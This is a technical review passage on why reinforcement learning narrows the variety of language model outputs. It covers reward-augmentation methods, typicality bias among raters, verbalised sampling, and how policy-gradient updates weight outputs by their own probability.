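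Part of this dispute comes from two different uses of the term. GX-Chen and colleagues analyse a forward penalty towards the *reference model*. Minimising the forward divergence from the *target* to the policy is a different procedure, which does reward coverage. It amounts to supervised fine-tuning on samples from the target. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) notes that drawing those samples is intractable, but some methods approximate the procedure by sampling many outputs and fine-tuning on the good ones.

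The remaining disagreement is about how flexible language models are. A policy that can represent any distribution will match the target exactly, so the direction of the divergence doesn't affect where training ends. GX-Chen and colleagues reason from this case. Dymetman, who also co-wrote the paper with Kruszewski, thinks that policies in practice are typically more restricted. When a restricted policy can't match the target, the direction determines which approximation of the target it ends at.

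### Raising the reward of unlikely good outputs

GX-Chen and colleagues prefer to change the target. They count a distribution as diverse if all high-reward outputs have high probability, which is more demanding than keeping the reference odds. Setting the target probabilities of two outputs equal in the odds formula shows how much extra reward the less likely one needs. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), supplies that amount. From each batch it takes the outputs whose reward reaches a threshold τ and picks as an anchor $z$ the one that the reference model finds most likely. Every other output above the threshold then receives the reward

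$$\bar{r}(y) = r(z) + \beta \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

Outputs below the threshold keep their original reward. In the three-answer example with β = 0.1, A is the anchor with a reward of 1, and B's reward rises to 1 + 0.1 × log 2.5, or about 1.09. This changes the target probabilities of A and B from 0.71 and 0.29 to an even split, with C still near zero. The reference model still makes bad outputs less likely, but it no longer affects the relative probabilities of the good ones.

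The method has two drawbacks. It erases quality differences above τ, so the threshold has to mark a real boundary between good and bad. It also equalises probability across individual texts rather than ideas, so an idea with a thousand correct phrasings will get a thousand times the probability of an idea with only one.

In the simplest test, Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, had to pick 1 or 2 at random, with a reward of 1 for either number in the right format. Under ordinary KL-regularised training, all but one of the runs ended up giving a single number, usually 1, which the starting model favoured. With MARA, many runs stayed close to an even split and learned the format just as well. The objective cannot fully explain the ordinary runs, though GX-Chen and colleagues present them as a consequence of it. When rewards are equal, the target distribution keeps the starting model's odds, yet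 in a minority of runs a model that favoured 1 ended up always giving 2. Something in the training process must have added to the imbalance.

They also trained Qwen3-1.7B on chat prompts with a reward model and sampled ten answers to each test prompt. The table compares MARA with GRPO and the closely related RLOO on scores from a second reward model not used in training and on three measures of variety.

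| | Held-out reward | Variety of wording | Variety of meaning (embeddings) | Distinct kinds of answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 1.17 | 0.41 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 0.50 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 0.51 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 1.45 | 0.54 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward KL | 1.60 | 0.57 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

MARA with forward KL scored best on held-out reward, variety of wording and number of distinct kinds of answer. The reverse-KL version's lead over GRPO in kinds of answer is within the noise, as the standard errors are about 0.25. Neither version recovered the variety of meaning the model had before training.

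The last experiment used a model that designs drug molecules, with a budget of 10,000 evaluations per run. On the first of two tasks, MARA found 6,834 distinct molecules above a reward of 0.80, compared with 6,569 for REINVENT, a leading method in that field. At the stricter threshold of 0.85 on the second task, it found 1,235 compared with 1,098. But MARA's molecules on the first task covered a narrower range of structures, with 59 groups of structurally dissimilar molecules compared with 67 for REINVENT.

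## When human raters prefer familiar text

The target distribution keeps the reference model's odds between two answers only if their rewards are equal, and human raters may reward more than quality. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue that raters systematically prefer text that feels familiar. They call this typicality bias and consider it a major cause of mode collapse. On their account, even a perfect reward model and optimiser would narrow the policy, because the raters' comparisons are already biased.

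Psychologists have firmly established that people tend to like things more after repeated exposure and to judge text that is easy to process as truer and better. Those findings predate language models, so the effect on raters of model outputs needed to be measured separately.

### How the bias sharpens the target

Zhang and colleagues write the reward as

$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \epsilon(x)$$

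Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is the answer's real quality, α is the strength of the bias, and $\epsilon(x)$ is noise that depends only on the prompt. A base model's log-probability serves as the measure of familiarity, because pretraining teaches the model what text usually looks like. For a single prompt, substituting this reward into the target formula gives

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\; e^{\left[r_{\text{true}}(y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y) + \epsilon\right]/\beta}$$

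The noise multiplies every answer's probability by the same factor, so it cancels. The exponential of $(\alpha/\beta)\log \pi_{\text{ref}}$ is $\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\alpha/\beta}$, which combines with the $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ already in front:

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{1+\alpha/\beta}\; e^{r_{\text{true}}(y)/\beta}$$

The last factor is the same for all answers of equal true quality, so their target probabilities are the reference probabilities raised to the power 1 + α/β and rescaled. This power is above one for any positive α, so the result is sharpening in the exact sense.

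Suppose the reference model gives three equally good jokes probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If α equals β, the power is 2, and squaring and renormalizing gives about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. If β is a tenth of α, the power is 11, and the first joke's probability rises to about 0.996.

So with biased raters, unlike unbiased ones, lowering β widens the odds between equally good answers. Setting two target probabilities equal shows how much better a rarer answer B has to be to draw level with A:

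$$r_{\text{true}}(B) - r_{\text{true}}(A) = (\alpha + \beta)\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}$$

As β falls to zero, the handicap from the KL penalty disappears, but the part due to α remains because it comes from the reward. With no penalty, the best policy always gives the most familiar of the equally good answers. A program that checks answers does not reward familiarity, so typicality bias cannot explain narrowing during RLVR itself.

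The derivation also uses $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for two models that usually differ. The KL penalty is normally measured against the SFT model, while a base model is the better proxy for what people find familiar. If we separate them, the target for equally good answers is proportional to $\pi_{\text{SFT}} \times \pi_{\text{base}}^{\alpha/\beta}$. Between two such answers, this increases the odds of the one the SFT model finds likelier only where the base model also gives it the higher probability.

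### Measuring the bias

To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated each answer separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt in which both answers had the same correctness rating. They then fitted a Bradley–Terry model to predict which answer received the higher helpfulness rating from the difference in the two answers' average log-probability per token.

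The estimate was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model (95% interval roughly 0.43 to 0.71) and 0.65 with GLM 4.5 (roughly 0.51 to 0.79). Both standard errors were about 0.07. An answer that was one standard deviation more typical than its rival won about 59% of the time. When the fit included all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for correctness, the estimates fell to 0.46 and 0.49.

These numbers cannot be used directly in 1 + α/β, because the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer, which is a sum over tokens, whereas the fit used the average per token. For answers of 200 tokens, we have to divide 0.57 by 200, which gives about 0.003. The power is then about 1.03 instead of 6.7 at β = 0.1, and about 3.9 instead of 571 at β = 0.001. If the answers differ in length, each has its own power and the simple law no longer holds.

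Even a power of 1.03 matters because long texts have large log-probabilities. Under the Llama estimate, an answer one standard deviation more typical than another has 1.42 times the odds of being preferred. At β = 0.1, the target multiplies that answer's odds of being generated, relative to the less typical one, by $1.42^{10}$, or about 33.

This factor favours text that is predictable token by token, which need not be the most common *kind* of text. Suppose a base model writes formulaic stories 30% of the time and unusual ones 70% of the time, and each formulaic story is one standard deviation more typical. Each unusual story is less likely, but there are far more of them. Multiplying the formulaic stories' odds by 33 raises their share from 30% to 93%. The odds between individual stories sharpen, but the kind of story that was originally rarer becomes dominant.

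Zhang and colleagues also ran a looser check on four other preference datasets. They sampled 2,500 pairs from each and counted how often the preferred answer had the higher probability under a base model. Across five base models, the rate ranged from 51.6% to 61.7%, with 50% expected by chance. This check did not control for correctness, and GPT-4 rated the answers in one of the datasets.

### Is familiarity standing in for quality?

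α could be positive even if raters cared only about clarity and not about familiarity, because muddled answers are usually both less helpful and less likely under a base model. Comparing answers with equal correctness ratings does not rule this out, because they may still differ in tone, completeness or organisation. Coarse scores also hide differences between answers. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), which studied a successor to the HelpSteer dataset, found that annotators consistently preferred one answer in 45.5% of pairs with the same helpfulness score.

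If raters prefer likelier answers because they are clearer, part of the α term belongs in $r_{\text{true}}$. The target distribution is the same either way, but in this case the answers were never equally good, and developers want the model to favour the likelier one.

Likelihood is a poor general measure of quality, though. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, cite earlier findings that the quality of generated text is lower when its likelihood is very high or very low. A coefficient fitted to ordinary answers may therefore be wrong for the very predictable answers that the formula pushes a policy towards. They also tried to isolate the effect by comparing more and less predictable stories of similar quality. The methods that made the stories of one model, Zephyr, less predictable also ruined some of them, and the study was left without a clean comparison.

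The most direct test of the causal claim would be to subtract the estimated bias from the reward, retrain, and see whether variety returns. Zhang and colleagues leave correcting reward models to future work, so their evidence remains correlational.

The evidence is mixed when language models do the rating. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) examined why model judges favour answers from their own model family. Judges assigned these answers about twice as much probability per token, and adjusting for this difference cut the estimated favouritism by 61%. The paper does not establish whether likelihood caused the preference.

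Nik Khah and Bahreini followed two 7-billion-parameter model families through training and asked each version which of two stories was better. The OLMo-2 base model slightly preferred the more predictable story, by 2 to 3 percentage points on an average pair, while the base model behind Zephyr showed no clear preference. Later training did not increase the preference by as much as one point in any judge. But with only ten prompts, they could not rule out a shift of about 5 points on the pairs that differed most in predictability.

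They also used an unrelated base model to measure the surprisal per token of stories that these models wrote. If preference training rewards predictability, stories should be more predictable after DPO than after SFT alone. Compared with stories written before SFT, OLMo-2's had 9.2% lower surprisal after SFT and 7.0% lower surprisal after DPO. For Zephyr, the figures were 24.9% and 24.0%. DPO did not make the stories more predictable by this measure, which is evidence against a strong typicality effect in these two families. DPO could still have reduced variety, because a model can write the same moderately surprising story every time.

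Tuned models are not always less varied than people. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) compared how often two responses coincide when they come from models and from people. On survey questions, three of the four instruction-tuned models had typical rates 1.6 to 2.9 times the human rate. On programming problems, where they measured structural similarity, the ratios ran from 0.74 to 1.64, so some models varied more than human programmers. Because the comparison is with people rather than with the models before tuning, a tuned model could have sharpened and still be more varied than people.

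### Asking for several answers at once

Zhang and colleagues also proposed verbalised sampling, a remedy that needs no retraining. The user asks the model for several answers and their probabilities, for example five jokes about coffee and how likely each one is.

The argument is that a collapsed model gives the most typical response to any request. The most typical response to a request for one joke is a stock joke, but a typical list contains different jokes. By the same argument, the most typical response to a request for a distribution can approximate the distribution the model learned in pretraining.

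The test used 100 prompts each for poems, stories and jokes, with 30 outputs per prompt from each method. The measured scores in the table are based on the distance between embeddings and averaged over several models, with a maximum of 100. The human scores run from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

| | One answer at a time | Five in a list | Five with probabilities |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
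| Poems, measured | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories, measured | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes, measured | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |
| Poems, human-rated | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories, human-rated | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes, human-rated | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

Verbalised sampling raised measured variety by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1. Asking for a plain list produced most of that gain, including about 90% of it for jokes. However, people who rated stories saw almost no benefit from the list alone, but a clear benefit when the model also had to give probabilities.

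With Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the judge, poems scored about as well as under direct prompting, though smaller models lost more quality than larger ones. A version that also asked for step-by-step reasoning increased variety further and improved quality in the larger models.

Verbalised sampling also helped outside creative writing, bringing simulated donations closer to real ones when GPT-4.1 played people deciding how much to give to charity. Direct requests for a US state returned California 95% of the time. With verbalised sampling, the probabilities Claude 4 Sonnet stated, averaged over ten trials, closely matched how often each state appears in a pretraining corpus, with a KL divergence of 0.12.

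Zhang and colleagues also applied verbalised sampling to Tülu 3's 70-billion-parameter model, whose base version scored 45.4 for variety on poems. With direct prompting, the score was 20.8 after SFT, before any preference data was used, and 10.8 after DPO. Verbalised sampling scored about 30 after DPO.

### What recovery by prompting can show

The Tülu result means that training had not erased the variety, since a different prompt could bring much of it back. The result doesn't show what had suppressed the variety, because a model narrowed by SFT or by the way gradients weight outputs could also list five different jokes on request. When a model writes a list, the earlier jokes are in its context, so it can avoid repeating them.

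A list can also match a distribution without the model sampling from it. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) tested GPT-4o on random choices. When the model gave one answer at a time, it chose the same side of a fair coin about 95% of the time, and its random numbers from 1 to 5 were far from uniform. When it listed five numbers in one call, the mismatch disappeared. More independent draws would have reduced the noise but not corrected the average, so the paper concludes that the model had switched from sampling to counting out a balanced list. Claude's stated probabilities may likewise match the pretraining corpus because Claude knows which states people mention most, not because it has recovered a sampling distribution.

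Later work also supports asking for several answers at once. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, compared prompts and got the most diverse answers when a single prompt requested all of them. But prompting doesn't recover all of the lost variety. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) restored pretrained weights in some layers of tuned models and got more variety in all three model families it tested, even when verbalised sampling was in use.

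The largest positive result concerns the names of fictional characters. For *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) collected 44,782 stories from 20 models, which tend to overuse names such as Elara and Elias. They had the model write a story with blanks for the names, then propose several sets of names with probabilities. This cut the chance that two characters share a name by 89% on average. Verbalised sampling has no memory between requests, so separate calls can still return the same names. Adding a running count of names already used raised the reduction to 95%.

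Banning the overused names made the models concentrate on new ones. This is consistent with a sharpened distribution, in which the next most likely name takes over when the favourite is removed, but also with most other kinds of collapse. Mozo Quesada and colleagues also cite Hamilton and Mimno, who traced one recurring pattern, Elias and a lighthouse, to 3,053 stories in an open model's post-training data. So a name can become a favourite because the training examples repeat it, whether or not raters prefer familiar text.

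## How an output's probability scales its own update in policy gradients

GX-Chen and colleagues' small model earned the same reward for 1 as for 2, yet it nearly always settled on a single number. Neither the target distribution nor biased raters can explain this. One possible cause is the policy gradient, the update rule that RLHF and GRPO build on. In its basic form, this rule scales the update to an output's logit by that output's own probability.

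### The update for a whole output

Suppose every complete output $i$ has its own logit $z_i$, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities $p_i$. The average reward is $J = \sum_k p_k r_k$. Raising one logit raises that output's probability and lowers all the others:

$$\frac{\partial p_k}{\partial z_i} = p_k\big(\mathbf{1}[k=i] - p_i\big)$$

Gradient ascent moves each logit in proportion to its effect on $J$, which is

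$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial z_i} = p_i r_i - p_i\sum_k p_k r_k = p_i\,(r_i - \bar r) = p_i a_i$$

Here $\bar r$ is the current average reward and $a_i$ is the output's advantage over it. The log-odds of two outputs equal the difference between their logits, so under very small, exact steps (gradient flow) they change at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j$$

The formula for the logits is old. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) starts its convergence proofs from it. The formula for the log-odds is the central theorem of *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, ICML 2026).

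Two outputs with the same reward have the same advantage $a$, so their log-odds change at the rate $(p_i - p_j)\,a$. If both are better than average, the odds increasingly favour the likelier one, which is sharpening. If both are worse than average, the likelier one falls faster and the odds move closer to even.

### Frequent samples against large single steps

Developers estimate this gradient from samples. When output $i$ comes up, the update adds $\eta a_i(1-p_i)$ to its logit and subtracts $\eta a_i p_k$ from every other logit $k$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Likely outputs come up more often, but each sample of a rare output moves that output's log-probability further.

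Suppose a policy outputs A with probability 0.6 and B and C with probability 0.2 each, and the reward is 1 for A and B and 0 for C. The average reward is 0.8, so the advantages are 0.2, 0.2 and −0.8. One sample of B raises B's log-probability by 0.208η, while one sample of A raises A's by 0.048η, but the policy samples A three times as often as B. The table shows how a sample of each output changes the log-odds of A over B, in units of η.

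| Sampled output | Frequency | Change per sample | Average contribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.6 | +0.12 | +0.072 |
| B | 0.2 | −0.28 | −0.056 |
| C | 0.2 | +0.32 | +0.064 |
| All | | | +0.080 |

The total matches the formula, since 0.6 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.08. The samples of A outweigh those of B only narrowly, and most of A's gain comes from the samples of C. A penalty on C raises the other logits in proportion to their probabilities, so A's rises three times as much as B's. (This breakdown depends on subtracting the average reward. Without that, samples of C would contribute nothing and samples of A and B would contribute +0.36 and −0.28, for the same total.)

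### Equal rewards with an exact gradient

We can follow this example to the end, because the exact flow leaves one quantity unchanged. A and B both have an advantage of $p_C$, so A's logit rises at the rate $p_A p_C$. Writing $p_A$ as $e^{z_A}/Z$, where $Z$ is the sum of the exponentiated logits, gives

$$\frac{d}{dt}e^{-z_A} = -e^{-z_A}\,p_A\,p_C = -\frac{p_C}{Z}$$

B's logit gives the same expression, so $e^{-z_A} - e^{-z_B}$ never changes. The sum of the three logits doesn't change either, because the updates add up to zero. These two facts determine the whole path.

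| Odds of A to B | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 to 1 (start) | 60.0% | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| 5 to 1 | 78.8% | 15.8% | 5.5% |
| 11 to 1 | 90.9% | 8.3% | 0.9% |
| 31 to 1 | 96.8% | 3.1% | 0.1% |

B is as good as A but loses more than half its probability while the policy learns to avoid C. B's logit rises by at most 0.41, however long training lasts, whereas A's rises without limit.

The natural policy gradient maximises the same average reward and leaves the odds at 3 to 1. An ordinary gradient finds the steepest improvement for a given change in the *logits*, while a natural gradient finds it for a given change in the *probabilities*. For a softmax policy, the ordinary gradient is the reward vector multiplied by the matrix $\text{diag}(p) - pp^\top$, and the natural gradient undoes this multiplication. What remains is

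$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j} = r_i - r_j$$

Equal rewards now produce no drift, and A and B end at 75% and 25%. After time $t$, each probability is proportional to its starting value times $e^{r_i t}$, which is the KL-regularised target at β = 1/t. So the drift in the table comes from measuring step size in logits, not from maximising average reward itself.

### A better output that starts out rarer

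If B's reward rises to 1.1, B becomes the best output and the average reward becomes 0.82. A's logit rises at 0.6 × 0.18 = 0.108 and B's at 0.2 × 0.28 = 0.056, so A's lead over B still grows. Under the natural gradient, B's logit would gain on A's from the start, at a rate of 0.1.

Numerically integrating the exact flow shows that A's lead peaks at about 3.6 to 1, when C still has about 6% of the probability. By then A's advantage has fallen to about 0.04, while B's is about 0.14, just enough to make up for B's lower probability. As the average reward rises further, B's larger advantage becomes more than enough, and A's lead shrinks. B overtakes A roughly five times as far into training as the peak. Stopping training at the peak would leave a policy that had shifted towards the worse of two good answers.

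Mei and colleagues illustrate the same sensitivity with three outputs that have rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. From starting probabilities of 0.05, 0.01 and 0.94, the exact gradient soon settles on the best output. Swapping the first two probabilities changes the path considerably. The second-best output then starts with five times the probability of the best, and its logit initially rises more than four times as fast.

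Mei and colleagues proved that policy gradient still converges to the best output when the gradients are exact and the learning rate is suitable. After $t$ steps, the shortfall from the best possible average reward is at most $1/(c^2 t)$, where $c$ is the lowest probability the best output has at any point in training. They also showed that $c$ is never zero, although it can be tiny. If the best output's probability drops to one in a thousand, the bound guarantees nothing for the first million steps. The delay can be far longer when the problem involves a sequence of choices. *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* (2023), a survey, reports that in some long decision problems softmax policy gradient takes exponential time or more to make real progress, because the best action's probability gets so close to zero.

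### Is collapse inevitable?

Sinha and colleagues conclude from their theorem that maximising average reward *inevitably* collapses a policy onto a small set of outcomes. They argue that some outcome will always have a slightly larger $p_i a_i$ than the others. Its log-odds over them then grow steadily, so its odds grow exponentially. As its probability rises, so does its update, and nothing in the objective counteracts this. They hold that the collapse occurs regardless of the exploration strategy, entropy regularisation or optimisation algorithm.

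The theorem is correct, but it does not fully support the conclusion. In the equal-reward example, the odds of A to B grow without limit, but eventually only as the square root of training time, so doubling them then takes about four times as much training time. Growth slows because A's advantage over the average is $p_C$, which shrinks as the policy makes fewer mistakes. If A and B were the only outputs, neither would have any advantage and the odds would stay at 3 to 1. *ZeroVLN* (2026), a paper on training a vision-language model to navigate, states more generally that the expected RL gradient vanishes when all responses have the same expected return.

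Sinha and colleagues also write that the initial values of $p_i a_i$ determine which outcome wins. But with rewards of 1 and 1.1, A starts with the larger value and B still wins. Mei and colleagues' theorem shows that a worse output cannot win permanently when the gradients are exact.

The result also depends on the algorithm, since the natural gradient preserves the odds between equally good outputs. According to the paper's abstract, the log-odds change linearly with the difference in reward, but that is the rule for the natural gradient, not the one in the theorem.

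A KL penalty or entropy bonus changes the objective, so the theorem no longer applies, and the new optimum has finite logits. With the KL penalty, A and B end at their reference odds of 3 to 1, although training with the ordinary gradient from the reference model overshoots those odds first. With an entropy bonus, equally rewarded outputs become equally likely, and Mei and colleagues proved that training with exact gradients approaches that optimum exponentially fast.

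Near the end of their paper, Sinha and colleagues make the milder claim that probability-weighted updates *contribute* to collapse, including when rewards are equal. The worked example supports this milder claim.

### Inverse probability scaling

Their remedy is to divide each outcome's reward by its current probability, treating that probability as a constant when taking the gradient. This is inverse probability scaling (IPS). The factor $p_i$ cancels, and the logits change at the rate

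$$\frac{dz_i}{dt} = r_i - p_i\sum_k r_k$$

With IPS, if rewards are never negative and at least one is positive, the policy converges to probabilities proportional to the rewards. In the example with equal rewards, A's logit now falls at a rate of 0.2 while B's rises at 0.6, and the two end at 50% each. IPS therefore moves equally good outcomes toward equal probability, whereas only stopping the feedback would have left the odds at 3 to 1.

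Making probabilities proportional to rewards is an odd goal in some settings. If one outcome has a reward of 1 and 99 others have rewards of 0.1 each, the best one ends up with only about 9% of the probability. The result also depends on where the reward scale places zero. Adding 1 to every reward doesn't change the ordinary exact gradient, but under IPS it would give the wrong answer C a final probability of 20%.

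The practical version, IPS-GRPO, estimates each outcome's probability from its frequency in the sampled group. It divides the reward by that frequency, or by a floor ε if the frequency is lower, and then runs GRPO as usual. Suppose a group of ten contains six A's, two B's and two C's, with a reward of 1 for A and B and 0 for C. The scaled rewards are 1.67, 5 and 0. After normalisation, the advantages are about −0.20 for each A, +1.84 for each B and −1.22 for each C, so A is slightly penalised for being common even though it is correct.

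Sinha and colleagues first tested IPS-GRPO on grids with several equally good regions, where they knew the exact reward-proportional distribution. On a two-dimensional grid, GRPO put most of its probability on one region, while IPS-GRPO covered all of them and cut the distance to the reward-proportional distribution from 0.028 to 0.003. In four dimensions, the reduction was smaller, from 0.00052 to 0.00037.

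The next test trained Gemma-3 4B, a small open model, on HypoSpace, a benchmark of puzzles with several valid answers, such as finding every causal graph consistent with some observations. Any valid answer earned a reward of 1, and the test measured the share of all valid answers that appeared in the model's samples. The table includes FlowRL, an earlier method that aims to match the distribution of rewards.

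| | Causal graphs | 3D structures | Boolean expressions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GRPO | 16.0% | 31.6% | 9.5% |
| FlowRL | 12.8% | 26.9% | 10.7% |
| IPS-GRPO | 43.9% | 90.0% | 60.7% |

These are large gains, though the causal-graph figure is the best of the 15 combinations of group size and floor that Sinha and colleagues tried. The others ranged from 17.6% to 42.2%. Every run with groups of four scored 17.6%, barely above GRPO's 16.0%, presumably because four samples give only a crude estimate of how common an answer is.

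On one molecule design task, IPS-GRPO found 7,371 distinct molecules with a reward above 0.80, while REINVENT found 5,695. Above 0.85, the counts were 1,580 and 418. On a task with tighter limits on the chemical reactions allowed, IPS-GRPO found 1,478 above 0.80 and REINVENT found 1. The comparison leaves out plain GRPO, so part of the gain may come from changing the algorithm rather than from the scaling. If every molecule in a batch is different, they all have the same estimated frequency, so IPS multiplies every reward by the same number and GRPO's normalisation cancels it.

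Essays and stories have the same problem, because two samples are almost never identical. IPS can help there only if someone supplies a rule for which texts count as the same outcome. HypoSpace has such a rule built in.

Sinha and colleagues also ran a smaller grid experiment with two equally rewarded endpoints, one reachable by 35 paths and the other by 7. GRPO with an entropy bonus reached both early on but eventually went almost always to the endpoint with more paths. IPS-GRPO kept reaching both. The relevant probability here is that of the endpoint, not of any single path, so an answer with many possible derivations can start with an advantage over an equally good answer with few. An entropy bonus that rewards variety among *paths* may even increase that advantage.

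### How sampling noise locks in a favourite

The convergence theorems assume exact gradients, which credit B at every step even when B is very unlikely. With sampled gradients, B gets credit only when it appears in the group. In the example, a group of four has a 41% chance of containing no B. If such a group contains both A and C, the update reinforces A but not B. Once the policy gives A a probability of 91% and B 8%, the chance of missing B rises to 71%. Early luck can therefore compound, because whichever answer gains first becomes more likely to appear in the next group.

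On average, the samples of B that do appear make up for this, since each one has a large effect. But a single training run may never sample B. If B's probability on some prompt has fallen to one in ten thousand, and the run draws 64 samples for that prompt on each of 20 passes, the chance that B appears even once is about 12%. A slightly better answer that would eventually have become dominant under exact gradients will therefore probably still be rare when training stops.

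The number of successes that occur during training may determine whether RL sharpens at all. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) reports a threshold in the expected number of groups containing a success with a new action, using an artificial task in which an agent has to switch actions after its own attempts fail. GRPO sharpened the agent's existing habits below the threshold, while above it the agent discovered the new action and applied it to other rules. More training budget, repeated problems and continuing a run instead of restarting it all help to reach the threshold. The fitted relationship did not extend to new model sizes or to learning rates below those in the experiments, so it can't yet be used to estimate the threshold for a large model.

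### Reinforcement without a limit

In the forum post *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation*, Turner and Einhorn object to a related feature of policy gradients, which is that one kind of reward can keep strengthening the same behaviour forever. Their example is a model that completes "We had a" with "wedding" for a reward of 1 or "party" for 0.5. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm most associated with RLHF, computes the advantage by subtracting a learned estimate of the average reward from the actual reward. The example simplifies this by setting the estimate to the last reward received and adding the advantage directly to the chosen word's logit.

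The probabilities start at 50–50 and the estimate at zero. The policy samples "wedding" and the advantage is 1, which raises the word's probability to 73%. It then samples "party", which has a reward of 0.5 against an estimate of 1, so the advantage is −0.5 and the probability of "wedding" rises to 82%. The next time the policy samples "wedding", the estimate has dropped to 0.5, so the advantage is +0.5 and the probability reaches 88%. Every switch between the two words widens the gap by another half a logit.

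Turner's fix, action-conditioned TD error (ACTDE), subtracts the estimated reward of the action just taken. The logits for "wedding" and "party" then rise once, by 1 and 0.5 respectively. After that the estimates are correct, so the updates stop, leaving "wedding" at 62%. In this simple setting, each final probability is proportional to its starting value times $e^{r}$, which matches the KL-regularised target at β = 1.

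Einhorn tested ACTDE by having a tiny transformer play the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. PPO immediately learned to alternate between cooperating and defecting, which was the best strategy in this game, so its "collapse" was correct. ACTDE did not settle on a pure strategy. Its results varied between trials and drifted slowly towards either the softmax of the returns or random play. Turner and Einhorn thought random play more likely, which would be disappointing for a training method. A planned comparison on language models failed because the models never learned to play the chosen text adventure. Turner later added that RLHF seemed less responsible for mode collapse than it had when the post was written.

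A commenter replied that the advantage is well defined and that the oscillation in the example comes from estimating the average with a constant learning rate. The commenter considered this a side issue and saw exploration as the more general problem, since a policy that updates greedily on what it has tried so far may never try something better. Turner answered that ACTDE converges even with a constant learning rate, so the oscillation did cause the collapse in the toy example.

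With the true average in place of the faulty estimate, the log-odds of "wedding" over "party" grow at a rate of $p_{\text{wedding}} \times p_{\text{party}}$. This rate falls as "party" becomes rare but never reaches zero, and the odds eventually grow in proportion to time. So the commenter is right that collapse doesn't need an oscillating estimate, and Turner is right that the reinforcement has no limit. Better exploration would not limit it either, because "wedding" gets more reward and the best policy under plain average reward always outputs it.

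Whether a limit is desirable depends on the stakes. Another commenter gave the example of a warehouse robot that earns 0.1 for shelving a box and −10 for possibly injuring a colleague. If both actions started out equally likely, the robot would still choose the dangerous one about once in 24,000 decisions under ACTDE's softmax. A developer would want it never to do so.

### From single outputs to traits

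A language model assigns logits to individual tokens rather than whole answers. The same derivation gives each token's logit an update equal to the probability of reaching that point in the text, times the token's probability, times its advantage. The tokens also share the network's parameters, so reinforcing one answer changes the probability of many similar ones. Without that sharing, training would hardly work, because a single long answer might have a probability of one in a billion and would almost never be sampled again.

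Most developers use the Adam optimiser, which divides each parameter's steps by the recent size of its gradients. If every output had its own logit, this would largely cancel the factor $p_i$, and A and B would rise at nearly the same speed. With shared parameters the effect is much harder to predict, so the 11 to 1 ratio in the example illustrates the mechanism and is not a forecast for real models.

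The probability-weighted update may describe whole behaviours better than individual texts. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) states that a behaviour present in a fraction π of GRPO samples gains log-weight in proportion to π times its average advantage. If samples with the behaviour receive a fixed amount $g$ more reward than samples without it, this rule makes the behaviour's log-odds grow in proportion to $2\pi(1-\pi)g$. A behaviour found in half of all samples gains log-odds about 25 times as fast as one found in 1%. For Beam, a behaviour's frequency after SFT and its advantage under the reward together predicted changes during RL more accurately than frequency alone. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* also lists rich-get-richer dynamics among the ways a model's starting point shapes RL.

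Some traits spread without earning any reward themselves. Suppose all A-type answers, and only those, open with "Certainly", and the word doesn't affect the reward. In the equal-reward example, the share of answers that open this way still rises from 60% to 91%. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies such cases with the Price equation from evolutionary biology, which divides the change in a trait's average level into selection and changes in the trait during transmission. The selection part is the covariance between the trait and reproductive success, which here is replaced by reward. In a GRPO run on school mathematics problems, the initial correlation between an internal feature of the network and the reward was associated with the direction in which selection moved the feature, but did not determine how far it moved.

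In *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Apollo Research, December 2026), van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research have since proposed a broader framework for studying which training pressures make some traits more common. Their Trait Selection Decomposition measures those pressures, and they tested it across several training pipelines and models.

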